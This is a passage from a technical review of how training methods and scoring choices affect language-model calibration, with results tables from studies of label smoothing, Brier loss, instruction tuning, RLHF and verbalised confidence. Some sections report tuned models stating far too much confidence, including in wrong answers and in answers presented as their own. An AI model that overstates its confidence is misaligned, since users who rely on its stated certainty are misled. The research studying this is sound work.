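| TwitterPPDB | 0.085 | 0.063 | 0.096 | 0.089 |
| HellaSWAG | 0.126 | 0.057 | 0.119 | 0.021 |

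Smoothing raised ECE in all six in-domain comparisons and lowered it in five of the six out-of-domain ones. The contrast is largest for RoBERTa on sentence continuations, where ECE rose from 0.018 to 0.088 on SWAG and fell from 0.119 to 0.021 on HellaSWAG.

The smoothed targets explain most of the in-domain harm to calibration. If the true probability of an answer is $c$ and there are four options, a model that fits the targets perfectly outputs $0.9c + 0.1(1-c)/3$. RoBERTa was right on about 82% of SWAG questions after ordinary training. At that accuracy, the formula gives a mean confidence of 0.74, which would make the model underconfident by 0.08. On HellaSWAG, RoBERTa was overconfident by about 0.12, so lowering its confidence brought that confidence closer to its accuracy.

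Label smoothing therefore worsens calibration on familiar text but improves it on difficult unfamiliar text. Whether to use it depends on the text the model will receive, which a developer may not know in advance.

In Desai and Durrett's tests, temperature scaling made the label-smoothed models' in-domain calibration worse every time, although it should be able to correct their underconfidence. This is possibly because they fitted the temperature to smoothed labels as well. On SNLI and QQP, the ECEs after scaling were between 0.082 and 0.087, and a perfect fit to smoothed targets would give about 0.081 to 0.087. The ECEs on SWAG were higher than this explanation predicts, so it's at best part of the answer. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* reports the expected improvement on the newsgroups, where scaling reduced the ECE of a label-smoothed network from 0.048 to 0.025.

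### Brier loss and combinations of methods

Brier loss had little success in the 2022 study, but it did well when Kim and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa. Its one clear theoretical advantage over focal loss is that it's a proper scoring rule. Its gradient is also smaller than that of cross-entropy on examples the model already gets right. If we scale the losses to have the same gradient at $p = 0.5$ with two labels, then at $p = 0.9$ the gradient of Brier loss is 36% of the cross-entropy gradient, while that of focal loss with $\gamma = 3$ is 1%.

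Kim and colleagues combined Brier loss with several other methods. An entropy penalty adds a small term to the loss that directly discourages confident predictions, the effect that the focal-loss bound was meant to show. MixUp trains the model on blends of two examples, with their labels blended in the same proportion. The table shows ECE, computed with 15 bins, for models trained on all the data.

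| Method | Type of question | Film-review sentiment | Newsgroup topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.024 | 0.041 | 0.095 |
| Cross-entropy + label smoothing | 0.021 | 0.038 | 0.098 |
| Brier loss | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.071 |
| Brier loss + entropy penalty | 0.014 | 0.032 | 0.068 |
| The same + MixUp | 0.020 | 0.021 | 0.051 |
| The same + MixUp + ensemble | 0.028 | 0.016 | 0.037 |

Brier loss alone reduced ECE by about a quarter on every task. Adding MixUp and an ensemble reduced it much further on film reviews and newsgroups. On question types, all three together had a higher ECE than plain cross-entropy, but that test set has only 500 questions, so the differences there could be noise.

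The methods also make up for each other's weaknesses. With a tenth of the training data, Brier loss reduced accuracy on film reviews from 91.2% to 89.5%, whereas the full combination raised it to 91.8%. With all the data, the members of an ordinary ensemble became too similar, but both MixUp and the penalised Brier loss made their predictions more varied.

These results don't necessarily contradict the 2022 study. Kim and colleagues trained a different encoder on far smaller datasets for ten passes, twice Xiao and colleagues' maximum. RoBERTa's loss on new text rose late in training with cross-entropy, at least with a tenth of the data, so there was more overfitting for another loss to prevent. Kim and colleagues didn't test focal loss, so the two studies' preferred losses can't be compared directly.

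### Preserving what the encoder learned in pre-training

All of these losses change how strongly the labels affect the model's confidence. Another approach is to limit how much fine-tuning changes the encoder. *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models* gives an example of why this might help. As RoBERTa learned to recognise paraphrases among Quora questions, the researchers also measured its confidence on unrelated Wikipedia text, for which the labels make no sense. After three passes over the training data, its average confidence on this text was close to 1.

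The paper compares several ways of keeping the encoder close to its original state:

- LoRA freezes the original weights and trains only a small set of additional ones.
- Mixout randomly resets some weights to their pre-trained values at each training step.
- Joint training continues the pre-training task, filling in hidden words, alongside the classification task. It can use either the task's own text or text from pre-training. In the version with pre-training text shown below, the model also learns to match the original encoder's probabilities for the hidden words.

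The table gives RoBERTa's ECE without temperature scaling, averaged over five runs.

| Method | SNLI | MNLI | QQP | TwitterPPDB | SWAG | HellaSWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.022 | 0.041 | 0.024 | 0.101 | 0.014 | 0.088 |
| LoRA | 0.013 | 0.017 | 0.011 | 0.086 | 0.051 | 0.044 |
| Mixout | 0.017 | 0.011 | 0.012 | 0.058 | 0.008 | 0.075 |
| Joint training, task text | 0.007 | 0.013 | 0.006 | 0.065 | 0.009 | 0.076 |
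| Joint training, pre-training text | 0.011 | 0.012 | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.019 | 0.052 |
| The same + label smoothing | 0.015 | 0.019 | 0.008 | 0.022 | 0.012 | 0.016 |

Joint training with pre-training text and label smoothing reduced ECE on all six test sets. In Desai and Durrett's experiments, label smoothing alone made in-domain results worse. Part of the difference may come from tuning, since the paper chose the amount of smoothing separately for each task. ECE fell especially far on Twitter, from 0.101 to 0.013 without smoothing. Accuracy there barely changed, so the improvement comes from more suitable confidence.

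Changing the model less is not always better. With LoRA on SWAG, accuracy fell from 84% to 80% and ECE rose from 0.014 to 0.051. Joint training avoids most of this accuracy loss but needs more computation, and the best version also needs pre-training text, which developers may not have.

### Training losses for generative models

Developers can also use label smoothing in instruction tuning. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, trained Llama, Gemma and Mistral models on the same collection of instructions with and without smoothing, then tested them on MMLU's exam questions. Smoothing reduced calibration error with little effect on accuracy. Among the Llama 3 models, it clearly helped the one with 8 billion parameters but helped those with 3 billion and 1 billion much less.

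Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the vocabulary relative to the model. A small model has to compute a logit for every token in a large vocabulary from a shorter context vector. They argue that this limits how concentrated its probabilities can become, so smoothing has less overconfidence to remove.

Label smoothing also works differently with a large vocabulary. With three labels and a smoothing factor of 0.1, as Desai and Durrett defined it, the targets are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. A model that fits them exactly has a gap of 2.9 between the logits of the correct label and each wrong one. With 100,000 tokens, each wrong token gets a target of about one in a million, and the gap is 13.7. Rescaling that model's probabilities for the letters A to D to add up to 1 would still give a confidence of almost exactly 1, so the targets alone do little to make a model less sure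 about exam answers. The improvement on MMLU probably comes from a less direct effect on training, and Huang and colleagues suggest that smoothing helps the model keep a more varied set of internal features.

Smoothing is also harder to implement with a large vocabulary. Common memory-saving software for computing the loss often doesn't support it, so Huang and colleagues wrote their own.

*Influences on LLM Calibration* (2025) uses focal loss differently, to train a separate model that estimates whether a language model's answer is right, and leaves the language model unchanged. In one group of four tests, the estimator trained with focal loss had ECEs between 0.051 and 0.099. An estimator trained with a loss designed to improve ranking had ECEs between 0.177 and 0.276, and it ranked answers better in only two of the four tests.

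The focal-loss estimator clearly improved on the language model's own probabilities, which had ECEs of 0.097 to 0.261 in these tests. But Platt scaling reduced the ECEs of those probabilities to between 0.011 and 0.066, lower than the estimator's in two tests and slightly higher in the other two. Researchers who trained decision models in 2026 also found no clear gain from alternative losses after temperature scaling. The estimator's advantage was in ranking, with AUROCs 0.10 and 0.22 higher in two of the four tests. Platt scaling can't improve ranking because it adjusts the probabilities without adding information about which answers are right.

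## What does instruction tuning do to calibration?

The 2022 study by Xiao and colleagues was about fine-tuning encoders, which requires labelled examples for every task. An instruction-tuned model can classify text without them, because the user describes the task in the prompt. But the later stages of its training often leave it with confidence much higher than its accuracy.

### Reading the probabilities of option letters

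To score a generative model like a classifier, researchers write out the question, list the options beside the letters A to D, and end the prompt with "Answer:". They then rescale the next-token probabilities of the four letters to add up to 1:

$$\hat p_j = \frac{\pi(j \mid x)}{\sum_{k \in \{A,B,C,D\}} \pi(k \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $\pi(j \mid x)$ is the probability that letter $j$ comes next. Suppose the letters A to D have probabilities of 0.30, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. Dividing each by their sum, 0.40, gives rescaled values of 0.75, 0.15, 0.075 and 0.025. The model's answer is A, with a confidence of 0.75.

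Rescaling hides the other 0.60, which went to tokens that aren't option letters. This matters most for instruction-tuned models, which often open a reply with a word such as "Certainly" or "Sure". Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, therefore add an instruction to answer with a single letter. (This is a different Xiao from the lead author of the 2022 study.)

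Having a model answer with a letter doesn't always work. In *When Calibration Depends on the Scoring Rule*, Rasmussen and Qin (2026) asked BioMistral, a model adapted to biomedical text, to sort sentences from medical abstracts into five types coded A to E. In five of nine set-ups, it chose the same type for every sentence. They couldn't tell whether the cause was the prompts, a bias towards certain letters or something else.

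### Before and after tuning

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) drew wide attention to how training after pre-training can harm calibration. The pre-trained GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but further training made its calibration much worse. That training included reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which shifts a model towards responses that people prefer. OpenAI also credits this later training with making the answers more factual.

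Researchers usually test tuned models in a chat format, with markers that separate the user's message from the assistant's reply, and base models without one. A comparison like this therefore can't show whether the training or the format worsens calibration.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the effect of instruction tuning from that of the chat format. For each of six open models, they tested the base model, the tuned model with the same plain prompt, and the tuned model in chat format. They used questions from MMLU, measured confidence from the option letters, and calculated ECE with ten bins.

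| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned + chat | ECE, base | ECE, tuned | ECE, tuned + chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
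| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Both steps raised ECE for every model. On average, the training added 0.131 and the chat format added another 0.027. Accuracy also rose, by 3.7 and 1.1 percentage points respectively, but the Brier score got worse for all six models, so the extra right answers didn't make up for the worse probabilities.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues say their ECE covers the probabilities of all four options, but the reported values look like top-answer ECEs. The tuned Gemma 3 4B was right 58% of the time and has a reported ECE of 0.421. A model with that accuracy that always put all its probability on one option would have a top-answer ECE of 0.42. Pooling all four probabilities would give an ECE of only 0.21, because three quarters of them would be 0 and the gap there would be just 0.14.

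If these are top-answer ECEs and the tuned models were overconfident throughout, adding ECE to accuracy gives their mean confidence in chat format. This is about 0.86 and 0.90 for the two Llama models, 0.97 for both Qwen models, and 0.99 or more for both Gemma models. The larger tuned model in each family is at least as confident as the smaller one, so its lower ECE comes from higher accuracy.

The test set was probably small. Fifteen of the 18 accuracies match a whole number of right answers out of 285 (179 out of 285, for example, is 62.81%), and MMLU has a development set of that size. With 285 predictions spread evenly over the seven bins between 0.3 and 1, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an average ECE of about 0.05, so most of the base models may be close to perfectly calibrated. Most of the increases from training are far too large to be noise. The effect of the chat format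 is less certain for any single model, and for Qwen3 4B it is negligible, although all six models moved in the same direction.

*Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (Moore, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 base models of 1 to 13 billion parameters with their tuned versions. The main test used about 420 general-knowledge questions that psychologists had previously asked older adults. On the multiple-choice version, tuning significantly worsened calibration by many of the paper's measures and did not systematically improve accuracy. Confidence calculated from the probabilities of the option letters was well calibrated for most models but very badly calibrated for the tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral.

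They also checked whether the models were uncertain about the same questions as people. The correlation was mostly weak to moderate, and tuning weakened it. But tuning improved calibration by some measures when the models wrote their own answers instead of choosing a letter.

Some of these measures are hard to interpret as calibration. Many use entropy, which isn't a probability of being right. If a model gives four options probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is 68% of its maximum. Subtracting that fraction from 1 gives a "confidence" of 0.32, although the model's probability for its answer is 0.7.

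### Supervised tuning in many languages

The tuned models in these comparisons had usually been through several kinds of training. In their multilingual study, Huang and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, which continues cross-entropy training on example requests and responses. They tuned three base models on three datasets of such examples and tested them on exam questions in 42 languages (GlobalMMLU) and 29 languages (MMLU-ProX). The table shows ECE without label smoothing for two of the datasets, OpenHermes and Tulu 3.

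| Model | Test | Base | Tuned on OpenHermes | Tuned on Tulu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | GlobalMMLU | 0.051 | 0.317 | 0.185 |
| Mistral 7B | GlobalMMLU | 0.041 | 0.053 | 0.066 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GlobalMMLU | 0.023 | 0.071 | 0.073 |
| Gemma 2 2B | MMLU-ProX | 0.040 | 0.171 | 0.100 |
| Mistral 7B | MMLU-ProX | 0.150 | 0.132 | 0.129 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU-ProX | 0.143 | 0.159 | 0.163 |

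ECE rose in ten of the twelve comparisons, so calibration can worsen without reinforcement learning. The size of the effect ranged from 0.012 for Mistral to 0.266 for Gemma on the same test and tuning data.

Mistral on MMLU-ProX is the exception. Its accuracy rose from 23.8% to 27.5% with one collection and to 31.2% with the other. If it was overconfident throughout, its mean confidence rose less, from about 39% to 41% and 44% respectively.

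Confidence also rose in languages that the tuning data didn't contain. In Yoruba, the models became more confident with no change in accuracy. A developer who checks calibration only in English could miss this.

### When the result depends on the score

Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, found that instruction tuning had no consistent effect on calibration. The models had to assign each of 500 voice-assistant requests to one of 60 intents, such as setting an alarm or playing music. Calibration got worse with tuning in five of eight model pairs and better in three.

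| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | ECE, base | ECE, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 23.4% | 34.2% | 0.074 | 0.124 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 49.6% | 58.0% | 0.098 | 0.207 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 62.2% | 65.0% | 0.220 | 0.085 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.4% | 62.4% | 0.173 | 0.066 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15.8% | 29.6% | 0.157 | 0.179 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.4% | 43.8% | 0.380 | 0.448 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.8% | 64.2% | 0.396 | 0.329 |
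| Mistral 7B | 65.0% | 62.2% | 0.171 | 0.249 |

The change for Llama 3.2 1B is small enough to be noise, but the improvements in the two larger Qwen models are not.

Ganesh and colleagues measured a different kind of confidence. They had the models write each label as free text, then multiplied the probabilities of its tokens. A label with two tokens of probability 0.9 and 0.8 has a confidence of 0.72. They did not rescale over the 60 labels, so any probability that goes to another wording of the same label lowers the confidence.

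This can make a model underconfident. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B was right 68.8% of the time and had an ECE of 0.396. Overconfidence alone can't explain an ECE that high, because a confidence of 1 on every answer would give only 0.312. If a base model is underconfident, tuning that raises its confidence could improve calibration. The results are therefore weak evidence against the option-letter studies, but they show that the effect of tuning can change with the task and the way of measuring confidence.

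Rasmussen and Qin changed only the scoring. After the option letters failed, they used the full names of the five sentence types, such as "BACKGROUND" and "CONCLUSIONS", which have three to five tokens each. A name can be scored by adding the log-probabilities of its tokens or by averaging them, which avoids putting longer names at a disadvantage. A softmax then turns the five scores into probabilities.

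Averaging also makes the probabilities less extreme. Suppose two names have four tokens each and summed log-probabilities of −1 and −5. A softmax over the sums gives the first name a probability of 0.98, while a softmax over the averages, −0.25 and −1.25, gives it 0.73. When the names have equal length, averaging is the same as temperature scaling with a temperature equal to the number of tokens.

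The next table compares three models with 7 billion parameters on 2,000 sentences. Each ECE is an average over two prompts and three levels of numerical precision.

| Model | ECE, summed | ECE, averaged per token |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, base | 0.116 | 0.129 |
| Mistral, instruction-tuned | 0.237 | 0.096 |
| BioMistral | 0.097 | 0.290 |

BioMistral is much better calibrated than the instruction-tuned Mistral with summed scores but much worse with averaged scores. Accuracy changed by at most 1.4 points for either model, and the Brier score and cross-entropy show the same reversal.

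BioMistral comes from an older instruction-tuned Mistral with further training on biomedical papers, so this pair doesn't isolate the effect of instruction tuning. The first two rows do compare a base model with its own tuned version, and they reverse as well. The tuned model had the higher ECE in all six conditions with summed scores and the lower ECE in all six with averaged ones. (The base model was also much less accurate, at 28% to 57% compared with 66% to 70%.)

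The most likely reason is that the models differ in how extreme their probabilities are. With summed scores, the tuned Mistral needed temperatures of 2.2 to 4.6, and averaging has a similar effect because it divides by three to five tokens. BioMistral needed only 1.25 to 1.67, so averaging made it underconfident. Rasmussen and Qin didn't fit temperatures to the averaged scores, which would have tested this explanation.

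Summed scores should carry more weight than averaged ones because, once rescaled, they give the model's actual probabilities for the five names. Averaging is a common heuristic that doesn't give those probabilities. When each option letter is a single token, the two methods give the same result, so this reversal can't explain the rise in ECE that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found.

### Rewards that favour confidence

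After supervised fine-tuning, developers usually train the model on preferences. In RLHF, people compare responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and scores responses for reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the comparisons without a separate reward model.

If reward models give confident answers higher scores, RLHF will favour confidence whether or not the answer is right. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) tests for this by giving reward models the same response twice, once with a high confidence score attached and once with a low one. All the reward models it covers favoured the high-confidence version, though some did so much more than others. Language models also stated higher confidence after RLHF than before it. This is good evidence about stated confidence, but weaker evidence about the probabilities a model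 assigns to option letters, which are not part of the reward model's input.

Reinforcement learning can also produce overconfidence with an unbiased reward. Suppose that, as far as a model can tell from a question, option A has a 70% chance of being right and option B has 30%. The model chooses A with probability $q$ and earns one point for a right answer. Its expected reward is

$$0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q,$$

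which is highest at $q = 1$. Cross-entropy would be lowest at $q = 0.7$. A reward for correctness alone therefore pushes the model to choose A every time, and its probability for A stops showing how likely A is to be right.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compares reward schemes on mathematics problems, using three small models. Qwen 2.5 3B was overconfident after training with a reward for correctness only, but well calibrated after training with rewards based on the Brier score. The other models and datasets showed similar trends, except for one combination of model and dataset in which many answers had an invalid format. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't have to damage calibration, and its effect depends on the choice of reward.

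Xiao, Hou and colleagues attribute overconfidence after preference training to a problem they call preference collapse. Suppose 70 of 100 people prefer one response to another. A model that reflected their preferences would give the first response 70% of the pair's combined probability. Preference training tends to push this share above 70% and leave little for the other response. The researchers argue that this tendency carries over to multiple-choice exam questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one letter even when that letter is wrong.

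The preference-trained models they tested had ECEs between 0.142 and 0.201. The tuned Gemma models' mean confidences of nearly 1 are also consistent with preference collapse. But neither result shows that preference collapse is the cause, since a reward for correctness would concentrate probability in the same way. Preference collapse also can't explain the damage to calibration in the multilingual study, which used no preference training.

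### Calibration over meanings

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues ask why base models are calibrated at all. They study open questions, where a model can word the same answer in many ways. They sample 50 answers to each question and group them by meaning. If 35 of the 50 name Paris as the capital of France, the model's answer is "Paris" and its confidence is 0.7. The model is calibrated over meanings if 70% of answers with that confidence are right.

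Their argument extends the result of Błasiok and colleagues that a classifier is calibrated exactly when no remapping of its outputs would lower its expected loss. It has three steps:

1. A model is calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment based on its confidence would lower its cross-entropy. One such adjustment is "when the largest group has 70% of the probability, reduce it to 60%". The paper proves this step.
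2. Pre-training leaves no improvement that the model could easily have learned. This is an assumption, which the paper supports with proofs of weaker statements.
3. The adjustment is easy to learn if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how its own answers will divide between meanings. The paper proves only that such a model could make the adjustment with a small addition to its network.

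The third step is needed because a language model can change its answers only one token at a time. Write $p(t)$ for the probability that the next token is $t$, and $g(t)$ for the chance that an answer continuing with $t$ will end up meaning "Paris". To change the odds of "Paris" by a factor $a$, the model needs new token probabilities

$$p'(t) \propto p(t)\,\big[1 + (a-1)\,g(t)\big].$$

Suppose 40% of answers start with "Paris" and 60% with "The", and half of those starting with "The" also mean Paris. The total probability of answers meaning Paris is then 0.7. To reduce it to 0.6, its odds must be multiplied by 0.64, which changes the first-token probabilities to 0.34 for "Paris" and 0.66 for "The". To compute this change, the model needs an estimate of $g$ for each token, but it doesn't need the right answer.

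The theory also assumes that the test questions resemble the training text. Questions about common misconceptions would break this assumption, and the authors expect that models could be miscalibrated on them.

Three predictions follow. Base models should be calibrated when they answer directly. Training without cross-entropy, such as RLHF or DPO, may break this calibration because the first step no longer applies. Step-by-step reasoning may also break it, even in a base model, because the model can't predict its final answer before working through the problem.

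One study included more than 650 tests of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and more accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Many of the instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, and usually overconfident.

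Base models that reasoned step by step through mathematics problems were underconfident. Confidence here is the share of 50 attempts at a question that gave the most common answer. That answer was almost always right, but many attempts gave a different one. If 30 of the 50 attempts agreed on each question, for example, confidence would be 0.6 and accuracy would be close to 1.

Another experiment tested the mechanism itself by using LoRA to train base versions of Qwen2.5, across five model sizes and three answer styles, to predict the distribution of their own final answers from the question alone. The models that learned to do this well were also better calibrated. This is stronger support for the mechanism than the contrast between base and tuned models, which several other theories would also predict.

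The evidence on how supervised fine-tuning affects calibration is mixed. Supervised fine-tuning uses cross-entropy, so the theory gives some reason to expect it to preserve calibration. In a comparison of three versions of Mistral 7B, the base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the version that had also gone through DPO. But supervised fine-tuning alone raised ECE in most of the tests by Huang and colleagues.

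The two results may be compatible. Cross-entropy training favours calibration on text like the training data, and Yoruba exam questions are very unlike mostly English instructions. The tuning data are also far smaller than the pre-training data, so a model could overfit them as a fine-tuned encoder does. In addition, one study measured confidence from groups of sampled answers, while the other used scores for listed options. A developer therefore can't assume that a model is still calibrated just because its training stopped before reinforcement learning.

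## How is calibration measured when the model answers in free text?

An encoder divides its probability among a fixed list of labels, exactly one of which is right, whereas a model that answers in free text can word the same answer in several ways. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* points out that a model could name the capital of France with "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". If these wordings have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the model gives Paris a total probability of 1, but its most probable wording has a probability of only 0.5.

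Length makes the problem worse, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each token has a probability of 0.95, a one-token answer has a probability of 0.95 and a 20-token answer has a probability of 0.36, although the longer answer is no less likely to be right.

Researchers also need a way to mark free-text answers. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 to judge whether each answer meant the same as the reference answer. Marking errors affect the measured ECE. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives every answer a confidence of 0.9. If the marker rejects a tenth of the right answers, the measured accuracy falls from 0.9 to 0.81 and the ECE rises from 0 to 0.09.

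### Four substitutes for a label's probability

The simplest substitute is sequence probability, the chance that the model writes exactly the given answer, calculated as the product of its token probabilities. Ganesh and colleagues used it for the names of intents. It works as a confidence score only if each meaning has one likely wording.

Another option is to show the model its answer, ask whether it is true, and read the probability of the token "true", known as P(True). This turns every open question into a two-label classification, so ECE has nearly its usual meaning. One difference is that P(True) can be below 0.5, when the model assigns more probability to "false" for its own answer.

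Verbalised confidence is a number or phrase that the model writes, such as "85%" or "highly likely", to express how confident it is in whatever the prompt asks about, usually that its answer is right. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* cautions that the number is generated text, and may reflect training patterns, the wording of the prompt or the fluency of the preceding reasoning. Verbalised confidence still matters because it is often the only measure of confidence a user sees.

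*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) finds that stated confidences also tend to cluster on a few values that right and wrong answers share, even in models trained for calibration. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces part of the problem to a small set of components in instruction-tuned models that raise stated confidence whether or not the answer is right. Adjusting only the ten most important components greatly improved calibration.

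Finally, researchers can measure confidence by the agreement among sampled answers, as *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* does. If 7 of 10 samples have the same meaning, the confidence is 0.7. This estimates the chance that another sample would agree with the most common answer.

A small number of samples makes agreement look too high. Suppose a model is equally likely to give either of two answers. In 10 samples, the more frequent answer appears 6.2 times on average, so the estimated confidence is 0.62 instead of 0.5. With 50 samples, the number used in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, the estimate is 0.56. Estimates from 10 samples are also always multiples of 0.1, which lie exactly on the edges of ten equal-width bins. That paper avoids bin edges by using a smoothed version of ECE.

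| Confidence | What the number refers to | What ECE compares with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | The model writes exactly this text | The chance of one wording |
| P(True) | This answer is true | The probability of the token "true" |
| Verbalised confidence | Whatever the prompt asks about | The number the model writes |
| Agreement among samples | Another sample has the same meaning | The share of samples in the largest group |

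Only P(True) and verbalised confidence directly estimate whether an answer is correct. The other two measures estimate how likely the model is to write that answer, and they match accuracy only if the model's answers vary in proportion to its chance of being wrong.

### Is it enough to ask?

Tian and colleagues found that tuned models' stated confidences were often better calibrated than the probabilities of their answers. They estimated the probability of an answer from 10 samples, grouped by meaning, because many companies didn't release token probabilities. They were therefore comparing stated confidence with agreement among samples.

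The researchers tested five models, all since superseded, on trivia (TriviaQA), science exams (SciQ) and questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). With one prompt, the model gave a single guess and its probability. With another, it gave four guesses with a probability for each, and the researchers used the one the model rated most probable. Each cell in the table gives the ECE for agreement, one guess and four guesses, in that order.

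| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.140 / 0.068 / 0.054 | 0.256 / 0.234 / 0.065 | 0.451 / 0.389 / 0.203 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 / 0.024 / 0.041 | 0.219 / 0.201 / 0.056 | 0.445 / 0.350 / 0.198 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 / 0.072 / 0.072 | 0.181 / 0.204 / 0.048 | 0.409 / 0.345 / 0.274 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.151 / 0.071 / 0.069 | 0.266 / 0.196 / 0.105 | 0.405 / 0.386 / 0.231 |

With Claude 1 included, asking for one guess beat agreement in 12 of 15 comparisons, and asking for four guesses beat it in 14. Considering alternatives also reduces overconfidence in people, which gave Tian and colleagues the idea of asking for several guesses. They describe the gaps in their ECE as "(squared)", so some of these values may be root-mean-square errors, but this wouldn't affect comparisons within the table.

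Part of stated confidence's advantage over agreement comes from the scale of the numbers rather than from better information. After temperature scaling, GPT-4's Brier score on trivia was slightly better with agreement (0.077) than with one stated guess (0.084), though stated confidence was still better on the other two tests.

Phrases such as "likely" worked about as well as numbers for expressing confidence, but the researchers first had to assign a probability to each phrase. When they used the probabilities that 123 people had given the phrases, GPT-4's ECE on science exams was 0.148. When they instead used how often GPT-4 was right with each phrase on a separate set of questions, the ECE fell to 0.028. GPT-4 therefore used the phrases fairly consistently, but for different probabilities than people did.

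### Wrong options and the model's own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found much worse calibration when they asked the six open models from their option-letter tests to state a confidence. They again used MMLU's four-option questions, and tested P(True), a percentage, and a choice of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". The first two columns of numbers give the average ECE over the six models.

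| Method | Base model | Tuned, in chat format | Added ECE when the answer appears as the model's own |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.096 | 0.288 | 0.098 |
| Percentage | 0.393 | 0.608 | 0.179 |
| Phrase | 0.340 | 0.501 | 0.261 |

These figures can't be compared with those of Tian and colleagues, who asked only about the answer the model had chosen. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about every option in turn, and three of the four are always wrong. A model that is right on 80% of questions but states a confidence of 0.9 in any answer put to it would have an ECE of 0.10 on its own answers and 0.65 over all the options. The study therefore shows that the models stated far too much confidence in wrong answers, but not how reliable their confidence was in the answers they would have picked.

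The models' confidences were also inconsistent. Only one option can be right, so the confidences in the four options should add up to 100%. But when each option appeared as the model's own answer, their total averaged from about 198% to 315%, depending on the method.

The last column of the table comes from an experiment that tested whether confidence depends on who gives the answer. The researchers put the same option either in the assistant's part of the conversation, as if the model had written it, or in the user's message. Confidence was higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, by an average of 0.158 for P(True), 0.181 for percentages and 0.268 for phrases. The researchers call this ownership bias. Flattery would have the opposite effect, raising confidence in the user's answer.

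Some of the improvement in ECE from attributing the answer to the user is automatic, because lowering all the confidences reduces ECE when three quarters of the answers are wrong and confidence is far too high. The researchers also found that confidence was often similar for right and wrong options.

The effect also appeared outside multiple choice, on school mathematics problems, on TruthfulQA and on MMLU questions without options, where the average ECE differences ranged from 0.063 to 0.181. For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, the differences were 0.077 for P(True), 0.087 for percentages and 0.113 for phrases. But some models hardly changed. The differences for Qwen3 30B on the mathematics problems were at most 0.011.

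Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking the model for its confidence in that answer. This requires no training, but it could worsen calibration on easy questions, where a model may already be underconfident.

### One response or the whole question?

A generative model can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes response calibration, where confidence concerns whether one particular response is right, from capability calibration, where it concerns how often the model would get the question right over many attempts.

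Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia ten times, and it answers Sydney seven times, Canberra twice and Melbourne once. The agreement on Sydney is 0.7, but Sydney is wrong, so the ideal confidence in that answer is 0. The model's chance of answering correctly on a new attempt is about 0.2, which gives it about an 89% chance of answering correctly at least once in ten more attempts.

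Write $\mu$ for the share of attempts on a question that are right, and $s$ for the confidence. If $C$ is 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one, the average Brier score over responses is

$$\mathbb{E}[(s-C)^2] = (s-\mu)^2 + \mu(1-\mu).$$

The first term is the capability error. The second is the variation between attempts, which remains no matter what confidence is set before the model answers. With $\mu = 0.2$ and $s = 0.2$, the capability error is 0 but the response score is still 0.16.

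ECE can't distinguish confidence that a single response is correct from an estimate of the model's success rate on the question. If a model's confidence on each question equals its success rate, it is also perfectly calibrated for single responses. But a model that always solves half of the questions, never solves the others and has a confidence of 0.5 on all of them also has an ECE of 0, although its confidence differs from its success rate by 0.5 on every question. Yang and colleagues use the Brier score instead, and estimate each success rate from 100 attempts.

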